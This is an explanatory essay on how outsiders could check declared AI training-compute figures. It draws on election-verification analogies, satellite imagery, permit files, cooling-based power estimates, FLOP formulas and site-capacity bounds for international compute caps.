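Delegation does depend on enough people making use of it. In the systems that Henning, Demirel and Volkamer describe, a voter can have the machine encrypt a test ballot and then check whether it did so correctly. The machine cannot tell test ballots from real ones. They apply this to the Tübingen constituency in a 2011 state election, where the Greens led by 21 votes, so switching 11 ballots would have changed the winner. If every voter tested one ballot and cast one, half of all ballots would be tests, and the chance that all 11 altered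 ballots escaped detection would be:

(1/2)^11 = 1/2048, or about 0.05 percent

If only one voter in ten made a test, there would be one test among every eleven ballots, and the chance would be much higher:

(10/11)^11 = about 35 percent

Delegating the check seems good enough for the court draw, because many unrelated suppliers make programs that compute the standard hash functions, and a user can compare the results of several on the same input. Delegation is less reassuring when a check requires rare skills, because a citizen may struggle to find a qualified expert who doesn't work for one of the parties.

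### Four questions for any check

The judgment and the court draw suggest four questions to ask about any proposed check of a compute declaration:

1. **Are the inputs public?** In 2005 the public could see neither the test reports nor the individual votes.
2. **Can a layperson carry out the check?** If not, can the layperson delegate it to an expert or program of their choice?
3. **Does the check settle the claim without further trust?** Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters is easy, but it cannot show that the machine recorded the votes correctly.
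4. **Does a failure show who is at fault?** Otherwise a failed check may only start another dispute.

The fourth question arises because the court wants to refute unjustified suspicion as well as catch fraud. Henning, Demirel and Volkamer point out that many voting systems provide no way to tell whether a voter who complains about a wrongly recorded vote is right, mistaken or trying to disrupt the election. A signed receipt settles complaints about what happened to the vote after the receipt was issued, because it either matches the public list or doesn't. Without such evidence, states could argue indefinitely over whether a discrepancy came from cheating or a faulty instrument.

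| | Nedap machine | Paper ballots counted in public | Court draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inputs? | Only the totals | Yes, for people in the room | Yes |
| Possible for a layperson? | Only comparing the number of votes with the number of voters | Yes | The sum, yes; hashes and signatures need a program |
| Settles the claim? | No | Yes, for someone who watched throughout | Yes, if one participant was honest and the list of candidates is right |
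| Shows who is at fault? | No | Not always: a recount can correct a total without showing who got it wrong | Usually, but not if all participants collude |

### Why a training run is harder to check than a draw

The court draw does well on these questions mainly because its published messages determine its result. The judge the shares select is by definition the winner, so there is no separate draw for the messages to misreport. The list of candidates is an exception because it depends on outside facts, such as which judges are on leave.

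A training run takes place inside a building, and the record its owner publishes could be false. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP takes 750,000 seconds, or 8.7 days. To appear to be below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the company declares only 8 × 10^23 and publishes a false log in which the chips trained the model for 2.3 days and stood idle for the other 6.4.

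A layperson can multiply the figures in this log and will find that they agree:

10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 200,000 seconds = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The arithmetic is as easy as in the court draw, and the inputs are just as public, but the check shows only that the log is consistent. Cryptography cannot show that the log is accurate, because a company can sign and commit to a false log as easily as a true one.

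Someone with all the data and code could in principle repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. That would cost about as much as the original run and would not show what else the chips had done during that run.

### How a vote count becomes public

A vote count is also a physical event, and the German court accepts it as publicly checkable, so a standard of public checking can cover physical events. The public can check the count because it takes place at a known time in a room that anyone may enter, and because spectators can see and understand the essential steps.

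Watching a recording is a weaker check than being there. Stern and colleagues give the example of an official who films a draw from a transparent urn for later broadcast. The official could secretly film several draws, each real and apparently fair, and release the one with the most convenient result. With five candidates and five recordings, the chance that the official's favourite wins at least once is 1 − (4/5)^5, or about 67 percent.

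Watching can also increase people's trust more than their knowledge. According to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, researchers in Bochum had 150 people take part in a simulated online election. One group saw only a page confirming that their vote had counted. Another watched a livestream of a printer producing a QR code of their vote, and rated the system significantly more trustworthy. But people cannot read a QR code by eye, so they could not have checked from the printout alone whether it contained the right vote.

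Visitors to a data centre could see racks of machines and perhaps count them, but a permitted training run looks the same as a forbidden one. They would also have to stay for weeks in a building whose owner has good reasons to keep strangers out.

Voters cannot see what an electronic voting machine records, so the paper slip gave them a second record that did not depend on the machine's memory. It worked because voters knew how they had voted and would object if the slip was wrong. A training run has no equivalent of the voter, because the people who know what the chips computed generally work for the declaring party and may have reason to keep quiet about a false log. Outsiders therefore need evidence that the declaring party does not control, such as the traces a large data centre leaves in planning files, satellite images and electricity records.

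## Checking a declared data centre from public records

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof of a large data centre or next to it, where a satellite can photograph it. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives this as a key reason why outsiders can find such sites and estimate their capacity. It announced a public database of 13 American sites, which Epoch AI has since expanded to 96 sites in several countries, with a combined IT power of 15,100 megawatts (MW).

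The procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from a news report or rumour and ends with an estimated number of chips. Someone verifying a compute declaration follows the same steps, but already has the owner's number and checks whether the site fits it.

### Locating the site and dating its construction

A declaration should include an address, which saves the verifier most of the search, but a search is still possible if it names only a county. Epoch AI's analysts had read that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched free satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

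Three kinds of equipment together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling units** are rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, are smaller boxes in a row beside the building, without fans.
- **A substation** connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China it is often inside a building.

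A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

Satellite images from different dates show when the owner cleared the land, laid the foundations, put up the steel frame, closed the roof and installed the cooling. The European satellite mission Sentinel-2 provides frequent, free images with pixels ten metres across, which is enough to see cleared land or a new roof. Counting cooling fans requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and a recent image that sharp costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. An older image of the foundations, taken before the roof covered them, can show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install.

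The verifier and the owner also have to agree on where a site ends. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or chip owner and are close together, with less than 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb. Without such a rule in the declaration, the two parties could disagree about whether a nearby building belongs to the declared site.

### Reading the permits

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit file gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Forty 2.5 MW generators, for example, would provide 100 MW. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so the total is a rough estimate of the site's peak power demand. But the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that, so a low total doesn't prove that a site is small.

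Gas turbines also require an air-quality permit. Applications often contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Building permits, water permits and tax agreements can provide more details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local laws differ on which construction records are public, so how much a citizen can read depends on where the site is.

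Permits describe what a company intends to build, but it may build something else or build it later. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, to pass 1,000 MW of total power in July 2026. Epoch AI's database now puts that date around the start of November 2026. Plans are also easy to misread. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions a 250 MW solar project among Microsoft's plans for its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft is building the solar panels to match the electricity it gets from natural gas with carbon-free power, not to supply the data centre, so a reader who counted them as part of the site's power supply would overestimate it.

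### From cooling units to megawatts

The next step is to turn the cooling equipment into an estimate of IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The capacity of a cooling unit is the amount of heat it can remove, in megawatts. It is closely related to features visible in a photograph, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Epoch AI worked out these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The cooling overhead corrects for heat that comes from power supplies and lighting rather than from the computers.

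A second formula gives the power of the whole site:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Unless they have better evidence, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. In Abilene, the first two buildings have an IT power of 206 MW, so their total power capacity is 206 × 1.4, or 288 MW.

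One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the capacity in a different form, as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers conventionally count 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

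144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than one percent, but this is one of only two cases in which the analysts could obtain the true cooling capacity. In other cases they compared the model's results with other estimates, such as one based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors.

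More broadly, they judge that 80 percent of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value should be between 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five.

Additional sources can narrow the estimate. For Abilene, the analysts had six sources, some that reported power directly and others based on cooling or chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. The estimates agree well for such different kinds of evidence, but across the campus's eight buildings the gap between the lowest and highest is about 400 MW, enough for another large data centre.

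The worst errors come from mistaking one kind of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated 1,500 MW. They were suspicious because that was unrealistic for a building that size, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A similar mistake that led to a believable number would have been much harder to notice.

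The method should therefore expose an owner whose site can power four times as many chips as declared, but it could not expose one who understates the power by a fifth. These accuracy figures also come from companies that had little reason to disguise their cooling. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but a state that wanted to understate its capacity could still copy it and accept the inconvenience.

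### From megawatts to chips

If the owner declares the number and type of chips, the verifier can calculate how much power they need:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip covers the chip and its share of the server's other parts, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The verifier then compares the result with the IT power estimated from the cooling. If the site could power far more chips than the owner has declared, the owner should have to explain what the extra capacity is for.

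If nobody has disclosed the number of chips, the calculation runs the other way:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum for one chip according to its data sheet, and server overhead is the ratio of the whole server's power to that of its AI chips alone. Where the analysts have no better figure, they use 1.74 for the two overheads multiplied together. A site with 100 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1,200 watts would then hold about 48,000 of them:

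100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 48,000

The last formula converts chips to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet prints twice that speed because its figure assumes "sparsity", where the chip can skip zeros that occur in a set pattern. Someone who halves the printed speed for one chip but not the other will be wrong by a factor of two. If each of the 48,000 chips is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site has 120,000 H100-equivalents.

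All of this is school arithmetic, but the type of chip is not visible from above. The analysts usually infer it from who owns the chips and what that company was buying a few months before the building opened. The choice makes a large difference, as the database's figures for late 2026 show:

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
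| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Wuhu, China | Mixture of Huawei and Nvidia | 197 MW | 53,000 | 270 |

The Abilene data centre supports more than four times as much compute per megawatt as the one in Wuhu, if analysts have identified the chips correctly, but they sometimes revise their estimates. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had changed the assumed mix of chips, which now includes 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a slower model made for the Chinese market.

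A company's own statement about its chips is often the best source available. 404 Media quotes a database entry that lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips at one site, based partly on Elon Musk's tweets. Relying on such statements is reasonable in an industry survey but would be circular in an audit, which is meant to check what the owner says.

### What images showed in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists, best known for tracking nuclear weapons, compared images of two data centres with written records from companies and officials.

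The first was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each. This was true, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations on the eastern side. The 18 days between the image and the press release do not explain the discrepancy, because foundation work was still going on in late May and June, and the steel was nearing completion only around August.

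Khazna had also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the "initial project phase", which fits better with the 18 to 30 months most data centres take.

The Federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Negotiators could prevent such arguments if they defined each stage of construction by something an outsider can see. For example, "the roof covers the whole building" is much easier to check than "the structure is complete".

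The second case was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Musk's company xAI. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. In spring 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

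Images also helped estimate the power supply in Memphis. The local utility had published a Google Earth picture that marked an existing substation as 8 MW and the site of a future one as 150 MW. A third substation appeared later and looked about as big as the 150 MW one, which suggested that it would supply another 150 MW. The utility's own announcement supported this, but the match was inexact because the utility also said that the second substation was delivering 142 MW rather than 150.

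The cooling model did less well on Colossus. The Federation reports that the model gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. Colossus uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and each needs its own formula.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation's summary, they reasoned that it is difficult to tell the number of chips, the type of chips or the power consumption from an image. The Federation replies that images are still valuable for verifying visible structures and roughly estimating capacity.

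Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different claims. The images settled the state of a building in Ajman and the number of turbines in Memphis, both of which were visible from outside. The revision for Wuhu supports Heim and Pilz on chips. They seem too pessimistic about power capacity, which the cooling model usually gets roughly right, but they are right about power consumption. Epoch AI puts the average draw of these data centres at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and counting the fans cannot show where in that range a site lies.

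Electricity meters would show how much power a declared data centre uses, but the public rarely sees their readings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) says that even energy analysts in the United States lack detailed consumption data for individual data centres.

Thermal images are a possible substitute. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the British company SatVu has photographed the heat from a Bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu launched a second such satellite in March 2026. These images could help show that a declared site is running, or that a supposedly idle one is running too. They could not distinguish a Bitcoin mine from a training run, since both turn electricity into heat.

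### Horinger: a site with few permits

Much of the American evidence comes from local permit files. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among the sources for that site's timeline. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a campus in Inner Mongolia, lists none, although the analysts found one useful local government notice. Horinger therefore gives some idea of how well the method works in a country that publishes less.

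The campus belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Its three zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings, so the buildings' shape does not show which ones hold AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) distinguishes them by the cooling equipment on their roofs. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye ruled out that zone because modern AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and therefore much more cooling. Four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling remained, two in the west zone and two in the south. The cooling model puts their combined IT power at 286 MW.

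Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. Some of the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts" around them in satellite images. A satellite records the colours of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each. Another image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. From evidence like this, along with the lack of construction work and the cars parked outside, the analysts judged that one building was operating by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August.

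The analysts' late December date for the fourth building relies on the local government's notice that the building's acceptance filing was completed around 23 September 2026. They allowed three more months for installing servers.

The database does not credit Huawei with the full 286 MW. It has 170 MW for the three operating buildings and expects 216 MW once the fourth opens. The difference comes from a reported figure for rack occupancy in the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone around the campus, where about 76 percent of the racks are in use:

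286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

An average for the whole zone may not apply to Huawei's own buildings. A verifier estimating how much compute could be running there should use 286 MW, because an owner can fill empty racks without changing anything on the roof.

The number of chips is much less certain. Cottier and Bye took Huawei's estimated sales, assumed that four months pass between sale and use, and concluded that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting one 910C as 0.76 of an H100, they estimate the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

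This evidence is consistent with Huawei declaring either 40,000 or 140,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, so a citizen could not use it to audit a precise declaration. They could still safely reject a claim that Horinger is equal to Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Tennessee and the largest in the database by compute. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about eight times the top of Horinger's range.

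### Which steps a layperson can take

Public records do best on the first of the four questions to ask about any check, which is whether its inputs are public. Anyone can look at free images or buy sharper ones, and Epoch AI links each of its 96 entries to a spreadsheet with the calculations. However, the price of recent images limits access, and some places don't put permits online.

People without training can check a good deal with this material. They can measure a site's area in a free web browser, as Epoch AI did for three campuses, and count the fans in an image if someone has labelled the equipment. They can also count the turbines on a site and compare the total with the number a permit allows, such as 15, and this sort of counting is how xAI was caught.

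Identifying the equipment takes more skill. A trained image analyst with years of experience wrote the Federation's report, and calls interpretation "a complicated art" and a possible barrier for newcomers. Courses can lower that barrier. *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a webinar held in February, offered training in this skill. But even specialists misread the cooling at Fairwater, and a beginner with a labelled image has to trust whoever added the labels.

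Laypeople need an engineer to check the estimate of IT power for them. They can multiply the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, but they cannot judge whether that capacity is right. An engineer can, because manufacturers publish their products' specifications. A Chinese, American or Brazilian engineer could also build a rival model without the declaring party's help. Delegation is therefore more convincing here than for evidence that only one side holds. Few rival models exist so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis has one that also uses satellite images, but it sells the results to companies and does not publish them. A second open model, built by a group independent of the first, would make it easier for a sceptical citizen to believe a figure on which both models agreed.

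A failed check can show who is at fault only if the check is precise enough. If a permit allows 15 turbines and a dated photograph from an unconnected party shows 35, the owner must account for the other 20. But if a declaration states 100 MW and the cooling model gives 130, the owner may be lying or the model may be wrong, and the public record won't be enough to tell which. An agreement could set a margin in advance, perhaps a factor of 1.4, beyond which the owner must explain the difference or admit inspectors. About one honest declaration in five would still come under suspicion with that margin, if errors at declared sites are like those in the database.

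### Who uses the chips

The biggest gap in the public record is who uses the chips. Cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon rent computing power to AI developers, and the terms for any particular building are often secret. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its database, but a user for only 71. It labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Even in Omaha, where Google owns the chips, it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

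Ownership can be just as unclear, and the listed owner can change without any change to the buildings. Until late October 2026, the database listed the operator, VNET, as the owner of the chips at Bayin Ulanqab, a site in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* now lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as their possible owner and user.

In images of a finished site, cars in the car park mean that staff are at work and moving fans mean that the computers are producing heat, but neither identifies the customer or the job. Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as designed mainly for training and running large models, and the campus probably serves many customers. The fans on the roof would look much the same whether the chips spent a month training one very large model or answering millions of users' questions.

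## Checking a declared training run against the capacity of its site

Outsiders cannot see what a data centre's chips computed, but its power supply limits how much they could have computed. A verifier can work out that limit and compare it with the size of the declared training run. The comparison works only if both sides count operations the same way, and there are two common ways to count them.

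### Two formulas for the same run

The first formula multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. The second ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the training itself requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. One of the European Commission's worked examples, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

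6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This formula works for a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A "mixture of experts" uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those count. The 6 is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B using the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a detailed calculation.

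The same study compares the two formulas for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4, which is close enough for most purposes but not near a legal limit. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by one formula could be 1.1 × 10^26 by the other, so an agreement with a limit of 10^26 would have to specify which formula to use.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both figures and treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a false report. They acknowledge that this would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas.

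### What developers publish and what outsiders estimate

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulation, partly because developers guard a model's design and the size of its training data more closely than the number of chips. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of notable models, prefers the formula based on model design and training data when it can get the inputs, because the hardware formula requires a utilisation figure that it usually has to guess. It treats 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. In a study of how training compute has grown, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

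Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers rarely report training compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists figures for well-known models. Two come from the developers, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, are Epoch AI's estimates.

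Such estimates can be very rough. Epoch AI expects its "confident" figures to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31, each with 90 percent probability. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, since the running time and hardware come from second-hand reports. A factor of 31 puts GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate alone could not show whether the model exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold.

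If even second-hand reports are lacking, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It plots the scores of models with known training compute, fits a curve for each test, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. Anyone can get a released model's scores, so the estimate doesn't require the developer's cooperation. But a developer with better methods than its competitors would get high scores from less compute, so its honest declaration would look too low.

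The dates of the run would be the most useful thing a developer could add. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 percent utilisation in a 16-bit format, they would need 68 days to perform the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Even at peak speed they would need 27 days, so anyone with a calculator could reject a claim that the run took two weeks. Erben and colleagues present Meta's technical paper as a model of good documentation, but note that it omits the specific training timeline.

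### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The second formula assumes that a model reads a fixed set of text and learns from all of it. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces many attempts at a task and receives a score for each, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts also takes computation, which the formula leaves out if the developer counts only the data used to adjust the parameters.

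Counting only the training step of reinforcement learning can leave out nearly all of the compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. The training step therefore used less than 1 percent of the total. The ratio may be different for language models, but reinforcement learning accounted for a significant part of DeepSeek's total compute, and Erben and colleagues say they have little insight into how other companies use reinforcement learning.

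Sources disagree on whether a training run's total should include the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if developers could reuse the data for other models. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers should count it if the data are not publicly accessible, even for data they threw away.

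Suppose a developer generates 100 samples with a model the same size as the new one, and keeps the best 10 for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If all samples are one token long, the cost per parameter is:

generation: 2 × 100 = 200 operations

training: 6 × 10 = 60 operations

The Commission's rule gives 260 and the narrower one gives 60, so two honest developers could declare figures that differ by more than a factor of four for the same work. The samples might also have come from a different data centre months earlier, in which case the capacity of the declared site is irrelevant to most of the total.

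### The most a 100 MW site could do

Suppose that a declaring party says it trained a model on H100s at one site over 90 days, and that the cooling equipment on the roof implies an IT power of 100 MW. Epoch AI gives the power of Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for other computing equipment gives about 1.45 kilowatts, so the site could power:

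100,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 69,000 chips

An H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs now use as far as Epoch AI knows, is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. There are 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. At full speed throughout, the chips would perform:

69,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.06 × 10^27 FLOP

At 40 percent utilisation the total is 4.2 × 10^26, more than ten times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But the estimate of IT power could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, and the other inputs are uncertain too:

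| IT power | Chips | Utilisation | Possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 MW | H100 | 40% | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 MW | H100 | 40% | 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 140 MW | H100 | 40% | 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 140 MW | H100 | 60% | 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 140 MW | B300 | 40% | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

If an agreement capped training runs at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nobody could tell from public records whether this site had complied, because the cap lies between the values in the first and third rows. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be easier to check. Even at 140 MW and 60 percent utilisation, the top of the range that Erben and colleagues give, a site using H100s could not exceed it in 90 days. A breach is therefore implausible, although the true IT power could occasionally be above 140 MW.

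The last row uses the compute per megawatt from Epoch AI's database for Stargate Abilene, which has newer Nvidia chips. Those chips could pass 10^27 FLOP on the same electricity, and an analyst cannot tell them from H100s in satellite images. A cautious verifier should therefore assume the site has the most efficient chips its owner could have bought, even if the declaration lists others.

The owner might also install more chips than the site could power at their full rating. H100 servers running real jobs draw only about 80 percent of their rated power, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). An owner who planned for that could run about 86,000 H100s on 100 MW, which would raise the total at 40 percent utilisation to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

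A run's total compute depends on its duration as much as on its power. At 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP every 90 days, the site would reach 10^27 FLOP in about seven months, so these records could not rule out a breach spread over eight months. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 MW including cooling, could reach 10^27 FLOP in two years. He takes two years as roughly the longest run worth starting under a strict agreement, since a later run with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one.

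### Which declarations this can refute

A declared run is physically impossible if it is too large for its site. A company might declare such a run to hide a second site. For instance, it might release a very powerful model and attribute all of the training to a small, publicly known data centre. Dates can also reveal a false declaration. If a company says that a run began in March, but satellite images show no cooling equipment until June, a layperson can see the discrepancy.

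A party that breaks a compute cap has a motive to declare a smaller run than it carried out. Comparing the declaration with the site's capacity cannot detect this, because a site that can support the actual run can also support a smaller one. Public records can therefore show that some declarations are false, but they cannot confirm that a run was the size stated.

Suppose the owner of the 100 MW site declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP. That is about 2 percent of what the site's H100s could do in 90 days, or roughly two days' work. No public information shows how the owner used the chips for the other 88 days, which would be enough time to train a model with about forty times as much compute.

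*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to close this gap, called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A lower cap requires a more complete register. To show that less than 10^26 FLOP is missing, the owner of the 100 MW site would have to account for about 76 percent of its chip-hours. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the owner would have to account for 99.8 percent, because the site could perform 10^24 operations in about five hours.

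If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills provide a second record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's FLOP with the hardware formula. Where they cannot measure utilisation, they could assume a standard value. They would report the totals twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, or to accredited auditors, so the public would still have to take the result on trust. The reports would also be weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as with Google.

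### Runs across several sites

The calculation so far assumes that one model trains in one place, which is becoming less common. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) explains that training is outgrowing individual data centres because of limits on power and permits. Google has disclosed that it trained Gemini across several data centres, and the developers of INTELLECT-1, a much smaller ten-billion-parameter model, used computers on three continents.

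Developers can divide a training run among sites in two ways. One is to put different parts of the model at different sites, which must then exchange data constantly over fast links. Microsoft's "AI superfactory" does this, according to *PowerScale* (2026). The other is to keep a full copy of the model at each site, train each copy on its own share of the data, and periodically combine the changes. Combining them less often reduces the traffic between sites but makes training somewhat less efficient.

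An auditor who clears each site separately could miss a training run that exceeds the cap across several sites. Three sites like the one above could each perform 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, well below a cap of 10^27, but together they could perform almost 1.3 × 10^27. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found much larger combinations technically feasible. In their example, 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable connect 23 large data centres that together draw 10,000 MW. If 30 percent of that power went to cooling and other overheads, the same calculation would give about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days.

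An agreement should therefore apply its cap to the model rather than the site, and require the declaration to name every site used in the training run so that the verifier can add up their capacities. To check whether an unnamed site could also have been used, the verifier would add the capacity of every other site the developer uses. But public records often do not show which sites a developer uses.

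### What electricity data would add

Published meter readings would show how much electricity a site actually drew, replacing an estimate of how much it could draw. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but they expect such a coarse method to catch only large violations.

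Even if a perfect meter proved that exactly 69,000 H100s had run for 90 days, their utilisation would remain uncertain. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, the run could have used anywhere from 3.2 × 10^26 to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could tell whether the owner had kept to a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

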